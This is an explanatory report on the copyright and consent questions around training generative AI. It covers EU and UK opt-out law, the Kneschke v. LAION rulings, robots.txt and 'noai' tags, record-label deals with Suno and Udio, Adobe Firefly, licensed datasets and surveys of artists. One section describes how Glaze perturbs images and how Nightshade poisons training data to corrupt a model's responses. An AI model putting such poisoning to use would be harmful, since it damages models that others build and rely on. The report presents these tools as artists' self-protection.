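The European Union's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 lets research organisations, libraries and museums copy works to mine them for scientific research, and owners can't opt out. Article 4 lets anyone copy works to mine them for any purpose, including commercial ones, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. Both exceptions require lawful access to the work, so a developer that took a novel from a shadow library would struggle to rely on either.

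Article 4 allows copying unless the copyright owner opts out. This suits developers, who would otherwise have to find the owners of a billion pictures, but a failure to opt out is poor evidence that an owner agreed. An illustrator who has never heard of the directive hasn't opted out. Neither has one who died in 2015, before the directive was adopted, though her heirs still own the copyright. The claim that artists didn't consent can therefore be true even when the exception makes the copying lawful.

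The exception doesn't protect a developer from every claim, either. The Munich court that ruled for GEMA said it doesn't cover memorization. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court thinks Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives answers that infringe copyright.

For work on public websites, the directive gives machine-readable notices as an example of a proper opt-out, but doesn't define "machine-readable". The photographer Robert Kneschke's suit against LAION depended partly on what that term means. In 2021 LAION downloaded one of his photographs from a picture agency's website to compare it with its caption. The agency's terms of use prohibited automated downloading, but the prohibition was written in ordinary sentences.

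PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024) reports that the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under the research exception, partly because LAION gives its dataset away. The court also indicated that the agency's notice was probably valid, and its validity would have mattered if LAION had been a company. Kneschke appealed and lost on 10 December 2025. According to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, the appeal judges held that LAION could use both exceptions, because a notice in natural language wasn't machine-readable in 2021.

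Dutch and Danish courts had already disagreed about such notices, as Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes. Their cases didn't concern AI training, but they applied the same article.

| Court | Date | Is a notice in ordinary language enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg Regional Court | September 2024 | Probably |
| Amsterdam District Court | Late 2024 | Only if automated systems can detect and process it |
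| Danish Maritime and Commercial Court | October 2025 | It can be, if it is in a policy on a public web page |
| Hamburg Higher Regional Court | December 2025 | No, for copying done in 2021 |

The date in the last row matters because software that could reliably interpret a paragraph of legal English was rare in 2021 and is common now. The same notice might therefore be valid against a crawler that visits in 2026. The Hamburg judges allowed Kneschke to appeal again, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026). The court is due to rule on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

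Winning on machine-readability might not help Kneschke, since LAION could still rely on the research exception. But a company that downloads pictures from LAION's list makes new copies for a commercial purpose, so it has to rely on Article 4 and respect valid opt-outs. The AI Act also requires developers to have a policy for complying with opt-outs, and Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION* notes that ignoring them can lead to fines.

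### Britain's abandoned opt-out plan

British law is stricter about commercial training, because its exception for text and data analysis covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed a commercial exception with an opt-out, much like Article 4. Musicians including Paul McCartney and Elton John opposed the proposal, and on 18 March 2026 the government said it was no longer its preferred option.

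The government hasn't chosen a replacement. In the petition *Protect creators' rights*, Phelan called for a legal duty to disclose the works used in training. The government replied in August that it was reviewing how creators can control their work online and wouldn't change copyright law until it was confident that the changes were workable. In *AI and copyright*, a letter of 13 October, the chair of the House of Commons (2026) culture committee had to ask which minister was now in charge of the subject.

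For now, a company that trains a commercial generator in Britain probably needs a licence for Holm's drawings. It could avoid this by training outside Britain, as Getty found when it dropped its claim over training.

Other governments are still interested in the opt-out model. IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) describes a leaked Australian plan that resembles it.

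### Robots.txt and "no AI" tags

Most machine-readable opt-outs use robots.txt, a website's file of instructions for crawlers. To keep out GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, Holm would write one line with the crawler's name and another barring it from the whole site. She would need similar lines for Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's CCBot, and she can't list crawlers she doesn't know about. She could bar every crawler, but her website would then largely disappear from search results.

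Google lets site owners refuse training for Gemini and still appear in its search results. Some crawlers, such as Microsoft's Bingbot, collect pages for both search and training. An illustrator who blocks one of these could lose commissions from people searching for "fox picture book artist".

Crawlers can ignore robots.txt. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), a study of crawlers and 203 professional artists, found that most crawlers run by large AI companies obeyed the file, but ByteDance's did not. More than half of the artists had never heard of robots.txt. Its use against AI crawlers has nevertheless grown quickly. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by the Data Provenance Initiative, found that within a year site owners had closed about 5 percent of a widely used web-text collection to AI crawlers. The share was more than 28 percent among the collection's most important and best-maintained sources.

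A "noai" tag is a short instruction in a web page's code or in the message a server sends with a file. The art-sharing site DeviantArt introduced it in 2022. Universal Music Group (2026) announced a licence with an AI company on a web page that carries the tag.

Whether a "noai" tag works depends partly on where it is placed. Img2dataset, a program commonly used to download the pictures on LAION's list, downloads each picture directly from its address, without opening the page around it. By default it skips pictures whose server sends a "noai" instruction, but it can't detect a tag that exists only in the page, and whoever runs the program can switch the check off. An artist who ticks a "no AI" box on a portfolio site may not know which kind of tag she has chosen.

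All these notices apply only to a location on the web and to future visits. Suppose Holm blocks every AI crawler in 2024. Her robots.txt doesn't delete the drawings a company downloaded in 2022. If a parenting blog has reposted her heron, a crawler can still copy it there. If she took down her website, its addresses on LAION's list would stop working, but the weights of a model already trained on her drawings wouldn't change.

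Spawning tried to solve part of this problem by letting artists register the works themselves as opted out, wherever copies might be. Stability AI agreed to remove registered pictures from the training data for Stable Diffusion 3. The register helped with a model that the company hadn't yet trained, but it worked only if a developer chose to consult it.

Developers and creators still lack an agreed standard for opt-outs. Wolters Kluwer warns that intermediaries may fill the gap by charging crawlers for each page they visit. This could bring large publishers significant income. But if a crawler paid a tenth of a cent for each of Holm's 400 drawings, she would earn only 40 cents each time it visited them all, so such a service would be useful to her mainly for blocking crawlers.

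### Glaze and Nightshade

Artists can also alter a picture before posting it, so that it is less useful for training. Researchers at the University of Chicago built two free programs for this. The first, Glaze (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), is designed to stop somebody from fine-tuning a model on one artist's work, as the cover designer's brother did with Holm's.

Glaze uses the fact that an image model represents a picture as a set of numbers called features, which capture things such as texture and brushwork. The program picks a style very different from the artist's and makes a temporary version of her picture in that style. It then looks for small changes to the original's pixels that bring its features as close as possible to those of the temporary version:

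minimise ‖Φ(*x* + δ) − Φ(*x′*)‖, with δ too small to notice easily

Here *x* is the original, *x′* is the version in the other style, δ is the change and Φ is the part of the model that computes features. A person still sees a fox in loose ink, but a model trained on the altered picture learns a style closer to, say, thick oil painting. The team reported that Glaze disrupted more than 92 percent of imitation attempts under ordinary conditions.

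Nightshade applies a similar method to the subject of the picture and is aimed at general-purpose training. It might give a picture of a dog the features of a cat. In the Chicago team's tests, fewer than 100 such pictures could spoil a model's response to a particular word. The team wanted to make ignoring opt-outs expensive for developers, who would have to find the altered pictures.

Later research has weakened the protection that both programs provide. An artist can't update a copy of a picture that somebody has already downloaded, so protection that works on the day of posting may not last. Neither program protects the unaltered copies of Holm's 400 drawings. Glaze is still worth using on new work if the artist accepts the slight visible changes, but its protection isn't a good reason to post work she would otherwise keep private.

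### The record companies' deals

Licensing has gone furthest in music, where owners are unusually easy to find. NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) explains that the industry built its business around identifying who owns a piece of music and who contributed to it. Three companies also control a large share of famous recordings, so a developer can license a lot of music with a few contracts, whereas nobody owns a comparable share of children's illustrations.

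All three companies sued the song generators Suno and Udio in 2024. By November 2026 their positions had diverged.

| Company | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|
| Warner | Settled and licensed | Settled and licensed |
| Universal | Still suing | Settled and licensed |
| Sony | Still suing | Still suing |

The settlements made the services more restrictive for users. When Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, Udio stopped letting users download songs they had made, except during a 48-hour period for retrieving old ones. In July 2026 it added copy protection to its streams, as Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026) reports. The new platform that Universal and Udio promised was still in development in September, according to ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026).

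Suno limited how many songs its subscribers can download each month. Under its settlement with Warner, it also promised to replace its models with licensed ones. It launched version 6 on 9 September 2026 and retired the older models the same day, so a musician who had planned to finish an album with one of them no longer could.

The remaining lawsuits are still revealing what the older models were trained on. Sony identified 30,442 of its recordings in Udio's training data after a court gave it access, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno asks court to block UMG and Sony from expanding copyright lawsuit*. When the judge refused to add the recordings to the existing case, Sony filed another. Complete Music Update's *Sony Music sues Udio for a second time* (2026) estimates that the new case could lead to damages of $4.5 billion.

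### Whether musicians are asked and paid

A recorded song usually involves at least two copyrights. The copyright in the composition often belongs to the songwriter's music publisher, and the copyright in the recording often belongs to a record company. A session drummer who played on the track may own neither. When Warner licenses a recording to Suno, Suno has the owner's permission, which may be all the law requires, but the drummer may not be told about the licence beforehand.

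The American Federation of Musicians, a union, is suing Universal and Warner over this. The union alleges that the companies licensed recordings for AI training without telling or paying the session musicians (Houghton, 2026, *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts*). The case depends on a labour agreement that requires notice and negotiated payment when a company puts a recording to a "new use". The record companies reply that the agreement sets no rate for AI and that the union should raise the matter in contract talks. In September the judge was still considering their request to dismiss the case.

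The union has a good argument about fairness, whatever the contract turns out to mean. Houghton reports the union's point that the companies told the courts in 2024 that AI was harming human creators. The companies then signed licences and argued that the musicians on the recordings were owed nothing under the agreement.

Some artists get a choice, but it may not cover training. Artists who release music through Believe, one of Suno's partners, can decide whether to take part in its new products. Universal's planned platform with the audio company ElevenLabs will let fans remix only the songs of artists who opt in. In both cases the company describes a choice about features that use an artist's songs or voice, so an artist could refuse to let fans remix her song and still find that her record company had licensed it for training.

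Payment follows a similar pattern. Constantin (2026) observes in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* that record companies get paid from the launch of version 6, while artists must wait for a later product. Songwriters aren't necessarily better off than artists. BMG supplied compositions as well as recordings, according to ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Warner, BMG, and Believe Partnerships* (2026), but a deal with a publisher doesn't show what the songwriters received.

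### Adobe Firefly and its contributors

Adobe's Firefly is probably the best-known image generator trained on licensed work. Adobe trained it mainly on pictures that photographers and illustrators had uploaded for sale on its stock-picture service, Adobe Stock, and added openly licensed and public-domain material. Adobe advertises Firefly as safe for commercial use.

Adobe relied on a contributor agreement that let it use uploaded pictures for "developing new features and services". Many contributors had accepted these terms before anyone was selling image generators, and they couldn't withhold their pictures from Firefly and still sell them on Adobe Stock. A contributor who objected could stop uploading or leave, but leaving wouldn't remove her work from a model already trained on it.

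This is better than having no contract. The contributors dealt with Adobe directly and knew that the company would use their pictures commercially. But someone who agreed to "new features" in 2016 probably expected better search tools, and few contributors could have expected a product that would compete with their own pictures.

Adobe does pay contributors. It sent out its first Firefly bonus in September 2023, based on how many approved pictures each contributor had and how many times those pictures were licensed in a year. This rewards volume and sales, which may have little to do with how useful a picture was for training. Contributors also could not negotiate the rate.

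In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5 percent of Firefly's training pictures came from other AI generators, including Midjourney. Contributors had uploaded them to Adobe Stock, which accepts AI-generated pictures. Adobe answered that it screens uploads for problems such as trademarks and recognisable characters. Such screening can't establish whether the artists whose work trained Midjourney agreed to that use. Someone who avoids Midjourney over consent therefore has some reason to be uneasy about Firefly, though much less than if Adobe had scraped the web itself.

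### What a Fairly Trained certificate checks

Fairly Trained is a non-profit that certifies generative models. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer, founded it after he resigned from Stability AI because he disagreed with the company's position that training was fair use. To get its certificate, a developer has to show that all its training data falls into one of four groups:

- material that the rightsholder supplied under a contract for training
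- material under an open licence that permits the use
- material in the public domain
- material that the developer owns

The developer also has to explain how it checks the rights in its data and what records it keeps. Fairly Trained mostly assesses written answers, so a certificate depends a good deal on the developer's honesty. A certificate is still more useful than an advertisement, because somebody outside the company has asked specific questions and can withdraw it if the answers are found to be false.

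The certificate concerns permission from owners, so a record company's contract would satisfy it even if nobody had consulted the session drummer. The certificate also doesn't set a minimum payment. A developer could qualify using only public-domain books, without asking or paying anyone. This wouldn't be a fault, since nobody living would have a claim to those books, but it means that a certified developer hasn't necessarily paid any creators.

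### Openly licensed collections

EleutherAI, the research group behind the Pile, has since helped build a collection without Books3 or other unlicensed books. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection, which contains eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, old books and government documents. The team left out material whose licence forbids commercial use.

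To test the collection, they trained two language models with 7 billion weights each, called Comma, and compared them with models of similar size and training budget. The Comma models performed about as well overall as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2. They did better on tests of academic knowledge and coding. They did worse on some tests of everyday common sense, probably because people rarely publish personal blogs and hobby pages under open licences.

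At that scale, then, avoiding unlicensed text reduced performance only a little. The test doesn't show that the same would be true of a leading commercial model. The two Comma models were trained on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens, and the team had to repeat material to reach the higher number. Qwen3 8B, an Alibaba model of almost the same size, was trained on 36 trillion tokens and performed much better. Any of these models would disappoint somebody used to the chatbots on sale in 2026. A novelist might notice the difference most, because most modern fiction is under copyright and most novels that anyone may freely copy are about a century old.

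For pictures, *CommonCanvas* (Gokaslan and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result. The team trained a generator on about 70 million photographs under Creative Commons licences, and people judged its pictures about as good as those of Stable Diffusion 2. Most of the photographs had no usable captions, so the team used another model, BLIP-2, to write them. BLIP-2 had been trained largely on pictures from an earlier LAION list, so the captions came partly from scraped work.

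An open licence is real permission, but it is probably broader than some of the people who granted it realised. A photographer who shared holiday pictures in 2009 under a licence that required only credit might have imagined them in a school project. Generators also don't normally credit anyone in their outputs.

### Checking a claim of "ethically trained"

A person can test the claim by asking five questions about the product:

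1. **Base model.** Did the developer start from another model, or use one to write captions or produce training data? If so, what did that model learn from?
2. **Contract date.** Did the developer have permission before it trained the model? Did the contract mention AI training, or does it predate image and song generators?
3. **Right to refuse.** Could the people who made the work say no without losing other business?
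4. **Payment.** Who gets paid, for what, and is the money already reaching creators?
5. **Independent check.** Has anyone outside the company examined its data or its records?

Suno's version 6 is a good test because news reports have described it as trained on licensed songs.

On the first question, Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, said the company trained version 6 "entirely from scratch". But according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026), he described the data as licensed music combined with user data. Suno makes two versions of each song a user requests and learns from which one the user prefers. It says it didn't train on audio that users had uploaded.

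Universal and Sony argue that this indirectly brings the old models' unlicensed music into the new one. In a complaint filed nine days after the launch, they called the new model "fruit of the poisonous tree" and accused Suno of laundering its infringement (葉, 2026, *唱片巨頭再告 Suno AI 侵權 批其新模型為「毒樹之果」*). The strength of this argument depends on a detail that Suno hasn't made public. A record showing only that users preferred the first of two versions would contain almost nothing of anyone's recording. But to learn why users preferred it, a developer would normally need to analyse both versions, and if an older model made them, they reflect the music it was trained on.

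The timing of the Believe deal is also odd. Suno announced it on 8 September 2026, the day before the launch, whereas Warner's agreement dates from November 2025, which left plenty of time to train a new model. Suno and Believe may have signed much earlier, or Believe's music may play little part in version 6. Brody said it was the wrong approach to think of the partnerships as a way of acquiring training data.

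Version 6 does better for companies than for musicians on refusal and payment. Suno's partners control which tracks it may use, and Brody said the training data contains nothing from Universal or Sony, which haven't agreed. Individual musicians mostly depend on their record company's decision, and many will be paid only if a later product uses their work.

Version 6 is weakest on the fifth question. Constantin notes that Suno hasn't disclosed which catalogues it used or how much material they contained, which matters more given Suno's record. Universal and Sony initially listed 560 recordings in their lawsuit because Suno wouldn't reveal what it had trained on, and PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports that the labels named 60,202 more after seeing the older models' data. Suno has also admitted that it used a downloading program to get training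 audio from YouTube.

Version 6 can fairly be described as partly licensed, with no independent check. That is a real improvement on the models it replaced, but it wouldn't be enough for somebody who wants evidence that the musicians themselves agreed.

### Which claims a licence answers

Licensing can fully resolve the acquisition claim if the developer got its files from the licensor or another lawful source. It resolves the consent claim only for people who had a real chance to refuse. That could be everyone involved if the licensor is an independent songwriter who owns all her rights, but it might be hardly any of the performers if the licensor is a large record company.

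Licensing the training data doesn't settle the reproduction claim. A model can memorize licensed songs as easily as unlicensed ones, and may memorize more of them if its collection is smaller. A licence to train on a song doesn't automatically allow users to publish a near-copy of it. They would still have to read the product's terms and check the output as they would any other model's.

Licensing does little to address the value claim unless the contract also limits what people can do with the output. Udio's ban on downloads annoyed its users, but it keeps their songs out of the streaming services where human musicians earn money. Suno's deal with Believe, by contrast, allows songs made with Suno to qualify for distribution to ordinary music services. A session guitarist might gain more from a restriction on downloads than from her share of a licence fee, even if the union wins its case.

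## Finding out what members of a community object to

People use the familiar phrase "stolen data" for complaints that have little to do with training. A session guitarist might say in a survey that she objects to "stolen data" even though she would gain more from a limit on downloads than from a licence fee. If a community takes the phrase literally and admits only licensed tools, many of the people who complained may still be unhappy.

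At least six objections get mixed together:

- the developer trained the tool on people's work without permission (provenance)
- the tool takes paid work from creators
- its users flood shops, magazines and forums with cheap material
- people pass off generated work as their own
- using it bypasses the craft that the community exists to practise
- it uses too much energy

Licensing the training data can remove the first objection and may ease the second a little, but it doesn't address the other four. For example, a licensed model needs as much electricity as an unlicensed one of the same design.

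One person can hold several of these objections at once. In *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, a fan artist thought that asking permission would make AI much more ethical, but she still worried that people would use it to make pictures that demean others. An embroiderer accepted machine embroidery because the people who do it don't pretend that they sewed it by hand, but she objected to AI partly because its users do pretend.

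### Artists leaving Instagram and Facebook

In November 2026 CNN reported on more than a dozen artists it had spoken to who were leaving Meta's platforms. BNN Bloomberg's *Artists are quitting Instagram and Facebook* (2026) describes one of them, the British watercolour painter Matty Burnham. In 2024 he found that somebody had made AI versions of his paintings and listed them on fake profiles on Facebook, Instagram and Shopify. Another artist, Andrew Scott, found that strangers had used his work to generate Instagram videos, one of which passed 50 million views. He complained, but the account carried on, according to InternetUA's *Художники йдуть із Facebook та Instagram через використання їхніх робіт* (2026).

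The latest departures followed Meta's proposal to change its terms of service. Slashdot's *Artists Are Quitting Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports that the new terms would let automated software scrape websites belonging to the owners of business accounts, including portfolios and online shops. Artists feared that Meta would train AI on what it collected. The company moved the start date from 30 October to 20 November, then postponed the change indefinitely. Megan Wimberley, who founded Cowgirl Artists of America, called for a "Meta blackout" in October and is deleting her accounts. She also worries about parents' photographs of their children. Other departing artists cited Meta's politics.

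These people object to unlicensed training, impersonation, lost sales, invasion of privacy and the company itself. If Meta promised never to train on anyone's pictures without asking, Wimberley might be partly satisfied, but Burnham's impersonators could carry on using another company's generator. Removing every fake profile would help Burnham but leave the terms unchanged.

Counting the people who leave wouldn't measure opinion well either. Many artists find their clients on these platforms, so someone who objects as strongly as Wimberley may stay because they can't afford to leave.

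### Surveys of visual artists

*Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 459 adults who identified as artists or worked in the arts. Roughly half were recruited through social media, flyers at the University of Vermont and artists' groups, and the rest through a commercial survey panel. About 80 percent thought developers should have to disclose in detail what they train on. Sixty-two percent saw AI models as a threat to art workers, and 45 percent saw them as a positive development for art. More than a third of those who saw a threat also saw a positive development.

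Around half of respondents said they didn't need payment. The most popular choice, at 23 percent, was to go without payment as long as no commercial company made money from the work. Another 18 percent would donate their work for training, and 9 percent were uncomfortable with every option listed. People in that 23 percent might accept free use by a university but still object to a paid licence for a commercial developer.

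A newer survey, reported in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026), found far more hostility among the 378 professionals it questioned between October 2025 and January 2026. Ninety-nine percent disliked generative AI, 92 percent strongly, and 85 percent never used it in their work. Four in five believed they were competing with it, and 54 percent said it had reduced their income.

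Artists may have turned against AI between 2023 and 2026, but the two surveys can't establish this because their questions and respondents differed. Lovato and colleagues accepted anyone who identified as an artist, whereas three quarters of Jiang and colleagues' respondents lived mainly from their art. Jiang and colleagues found 343 of their 378 respondents through posts that artists in the first author's network shared online. They checked portfolios, which shows that the respondents were real professionals but not that they were typical. They also warn that a survey about AI's effects on the workplace may attract people with strong negative views.

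The written comments are more useful for telling the objections apart. One illustrator had tried Midjourney and another generator, and stopped after learning that the developers used artists' work without permission. A second illustrator stopped because the results were unusable. Both would count as refusing AI in the survey, but licensing the artists' work would remove only the first illustrator's stated reason.

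### Writers, musicians and hobbyists

Interviews suggest that even the wish for consent can rest on something else. For *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi and colleagues interviewed 20 people who were paid for creative work: seven artists and designers, six writers and seven programmers. The team recruited participants through acquaintances and the freelancing site Fiverr. Almost all participants wanted developers to ask before training on their work. All wanted payment, though many employees thought their salary covered it while they stayed with the company.

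One programmer was fairly comfortable with AI training because the tools were still weak, but said he would be much more reluctant if they could threaten his job prospects. A novelist in the same position might tell a community that she objects to the lack of permission when she actually fears competition. A freelance writer in the study didn't mind clients training AI on work they had paid for, but worried that a model could one day write a convincing novel.

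People also cared more about some of their work than the rest. A product designer said he wouldn't care if a company trained on designs he made for his employer, but would be "mad" if it used his personal projects. Hobbyists may object at least as strongly as professionals, since everything they make is personal. Designers and visual artists in the study preferred tools such as Adobe Firefly, which are trained on licensed or public-domain images. They wanted to avoid legal trouble as well as ethical problems, so some of them might accept a tool trained on unlicensed images if a court ruled the training legal.

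Novelists' worries about losing work are hard to separate from their worries about where the training data came from. Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical* mentions a British survey in which more than half of novelists thought AI could end their career. Many also believed that developers had already trained AI on their books without permission. A novelist with both worries might welcome a licence and still vote against the tool.

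These studies contain little evidence about musicians. Three of the 15 queer artists whom Taylor and colleagues interviewed for the "AI blender" study make music or musical theatre. Two of them were neutral about generative AI and one liked it, while nine of the other twelve artists disliked it. But three people are too few to represent musicians in general. The American musicians' union's lawsuit over licences that its members say they never heard about is better evidence that some musicians would refuse a tool even when a record company has approved it.

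Only one of those 15 artists lived mainly from her art, but many of them worried about other people's jobs. Several thought using AI privately or without pay was more acceptable than using it for profit. Beginners may care about provenance too. In *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025), novices tied their willingness to use AI features to permission and pay, and asked for visible signs of where the data came from.

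People who use AI tend to judge it more kindly. In Lovato and colleagues' survey, artists who had made art with it were less likely to see it as a threat. Using the tools may have reassured them, or perhaps only artists who were already relaxed about AI tried them. But some people use AI without approving of it. An animator told Jiang and colleagues that the pressure to use AI at work made it feel mandatory.

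### Creators who defend their use of AI

Some creators use AI in ways that largely avoid the complaint about permission. *AI-Experiment* (2026) describes a project with Hans Furer, a painter who has made a picture almost every month for more than 50 years. With his consent, the team fine-tuned an image generator on his paintings. Furer then painted some of its results on canvas, so nobody could accuse him of avoiding the work of painting. A strict critic could still ask what data the base model was trained on.

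In *One Artist's Personal Reflections on Methods and Ethics* (2022), an artist who generated imaginary plants from a large retailer's product photographs asks whether the retailer deserves a fraction of a cent for each one. The artist sees AI as the next step in making pictures, as photography once was. Taylor and colleagues also cite research on disabled artists who use AI to work in new media or to help with writing related to their art. A ban on all AI use would harm some of these artists the most.

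*Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025) compared professional artists with laypeople in an experiment and found that expertise still helps when people use generative AI. Lima and Redmiles (2024), in *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, ran an AI art competition as part of a study with 432 laypeople. Those who made images favoured their own for quality, creativity and effort, particularly when money depended on the ratings. A community should therefore be careful about relying on a member's own account of how hard she worked when judging her contribution. People who draw by hand are probably no more impartial about their drawings.

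### Does knowing how a model was trained change people's minds?

Telling people that AI made a picture lowers their opinion of it. PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* describes four experiments in which people thought a work less creative, and felt less awe, when it was labelled "AI-made" instead of "human-made". They were also less likely to buy a poster with the AI label. PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* reports a small effect on how people saw things like colour and shape, and a larger one on how much meaning and creativity they found.

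A bare label contains no information about permission, so these results mostly reflect beliefs about authorship and skill. Involving a human artist may reduce the bias less than people expect. In *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, Béchard and Kreiman surveyed 150 Americans, most of whom disliked the idea of AI art but were open to it if an artist heavily guided the tool. Yet in the experiments in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, the bias persisted even when AI had only assisted a person. A member who discloses a small amount of AI help may therefore be judged more harshly than one who hides it.

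To test the effect of knowing about training separately, researchers have to give everyone the AI label and tell only some people how the model works. Ionela Bara, a researcher at ETH Zurich, did roughly this with 100 participants, as she describes in Scientific American. She showed them 40 AI-generated landscapes and portraits in the style of the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla. They all rated how acceptable it was to use AI to make such pictures and to earn money or prestige from them. Half first read a short text explaining that the model learns from a large dataset of art images and captions, then generates new pictures from prompts.

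People who read the text found the pictures less morally acceptable, especially when somebody gained money or acclaim. In a second experiment, telling people that the art had sold or won praise didn't make it more acceptable. Bara writes that the explanation didn't change the pictures' aesthetic appeal, but the abstract of the study, *AI Contextual Information Shapes Moral and Aesthetic Judgements of AI-Generated Visual Art*, reports that appeal also fell in some contexts.

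This is evidence that an explanation has an effect beyond that of the label, but it doesn't isolate the effect of permission. The text never mentioned whether the artists had agreed to the use of their work. It also described training and prompting together, so some readers may have disapproved because typing a prompt sounded too easy. Sorolla died in 1923, so the pictures took no commissions from him. A better test would show everybody the same picture and explain the same process, then tell one group that the developer had licensed every image and another that it had not asked anyone for permission.

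*Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty* (2026) examined how people judge pictures from a model trained on the user's own past work. Viewers gave the user more credit, but they didn't like the pictures more and weren't more willing to call them "true art". If a community's members react the same way, better-sourced training data will win over some of those who care about fairness, but few of those who think generated pictures aren't art.

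Given these experiments, an organizer who opens a survey with a paragraph about how generators work will probably get less favourable answers than one who doesn't. If members need an explanation, it should be short and the same for everyone.

### Questions to put to members

The questions should concern one particular use, such as selling AI-generated prints at the annual fair, because somebody may accept AI for rough sketches and reject it on a stall. These five are enough for most communities:

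1. If the developer had licensed every work it trained on, with the makers' agreement, would you accept this use?
2. If the developer had asked nobody, but generated pictures were few, honestly labelled and took no paid work from anyone, would you accept it?
3. If you answered no to the first question, what would change your mind: labels, a ban on sales, a limit on numbers, something else, or nothing?
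4. Would a licence from a stock-picture site or record company be enough, or must each artist have had the chance to refuse?
5. Do you earn money from this kind of work, and do you use AI for it?

The first question matters most, but the answer can mislead without the second. Someone who rejects a licensed tool may still care about permission, because she may have two objections, each enough on its own to make her reject a tool. Changing one condition at a time helps to separate the objections.

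| Accepts the licensed tool? | Accepts the unlicensed tool if it does no other harm? | Likely objection | Rule that would address it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Provenance | Admit only tools with licensed training data |
| No | Yes | Lost work, flooding or deception | Require labels, or limit sales or numbers, whatever the tool |
| No | No | Craft, energy, or several objections at once | Keep generated work out |
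| Yes | Yes | The combination of harms | Either of the first two rules |

Suppose Holm belongs to an illustrators' forum. She answers yes to the first question and no to the second, because she mainly minds that nobody asked her. A man who sells dragon prints at conventions answers no to the first and yes to the second, because he is losing customers to cheap generated prints and doesn't care where they came from. A retired animator answers no to both because he thinks beginners should learn to draw. All three might have signed the same petition against stolen data, but a rule requiring licensed tools would satisfy only Holm.

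The third question helps with people like the animator. If he would accept AI for tidying up scans, a complete ban goes further than he wants. The fourth guards against answers based on a hypothetical licence that is much better than any on sale. Holm may picture a developer writing to her personally, and feel differently about a stock site whose contributors agreed to "new features" years before image generators existed.

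### Small samples and loud minorities

A survey that anyone can answer mostly draws replies from people who feel strongly. If 200 of a forum's 1,000 members oppose a tool, and 60 percent of them reply but only 10 percent of everyone else does, the organizers receive 120 votes against and 80 in favour. They would report 60 percent opposition when the true figure is 20 percent. With only those 200 replies, they could not rule out any figure between 12 and 92 percent. A survey can also understate opposition if enthusiasts share the link among themselves.

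A very small survey is unreliable even without this problem. Arts Law's *Answering the AI Question* received 36 responses from Australian creators in July 2023, and almost 40 percent of the respondents used AI tools. If the 36 had been a random sample, the true share could easily have been anywhere from about a quarter to more than half.

The organizers would learn far more by choosing 100 members at random, writing to each of them and reminding those who don't reply than by counting angry posts, which may all come from the same dozen people. If 80 answer and 30 of them oppose the tool, between 30 and 50 of the 100 oppose it. The percentage for the whole forum could fall about ten points outside that range in either direction.

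The replies should also be anonymous. One illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that being caught with AI art is "a death sentence" in any serious field, so members who use it are unlikely to admit this in a public thread. Others fear false accusations, and one artist in the survey now records the making of most pieces as proof.

A small group can have the strongest objection, so the organizers should report separately the answers of members who earn money from the work. Hobbyists may outnumber them and have much less to lose. If 12 working illustrators in a forum of 1,000 object to a generator trained on their pictures, the answers of the other 988 members can show how popular a ban would be, but those members can't give permission on the illustrators' behalf.

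## Writing a community rule and applying it

Once the illustrators' forum has its members' answers, the organizers have to turn them into a rule that a volunteer can apply to a stranger's drawing. They can ban generated work altogether, ban it above a threshold, give it a separate category, require people to disclose it, admit only tools trained on licensed work, or have no rule. They should also write down their reason, because it determines whether the rule should change when the tools do. For example, if a developer has licensed all of a tool's training data, the organizers would have little reason to ban that tool over unlicensed data, but they could still ban it to keep a show for human work.

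### Banning all generated work

From at least 2024, the art show at San Diego Comic-Con accepted AI images if exhibitors labelled them, didn't sell them, and disclosed any prompt asking for a particular style. 404 Media's *Comic-Con Bans AI Art After Artist Pushback* reports that the organizers dropped this policy about a day after artists complained publicly. Under the new rule for 2026, material created by AI "either partially or wholly, is not allowed in the art show". The show's coordinator alone decides any doubtful cases.

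Comic-Con made no official statement about the change, according to Animation Magazine's *San Diego Comic-Con Bans AI from Art Show*, so it didn't officially cite training data as a reason, though the artists who complained did. Karla Ortiz, a concept artist who led the complaints, called AI an exploitative technology that works only because developers trained it on artists' work. She also said that studios were cutting projects short, and that the show was giving generated pictures space beside people who had worked hard to be there.

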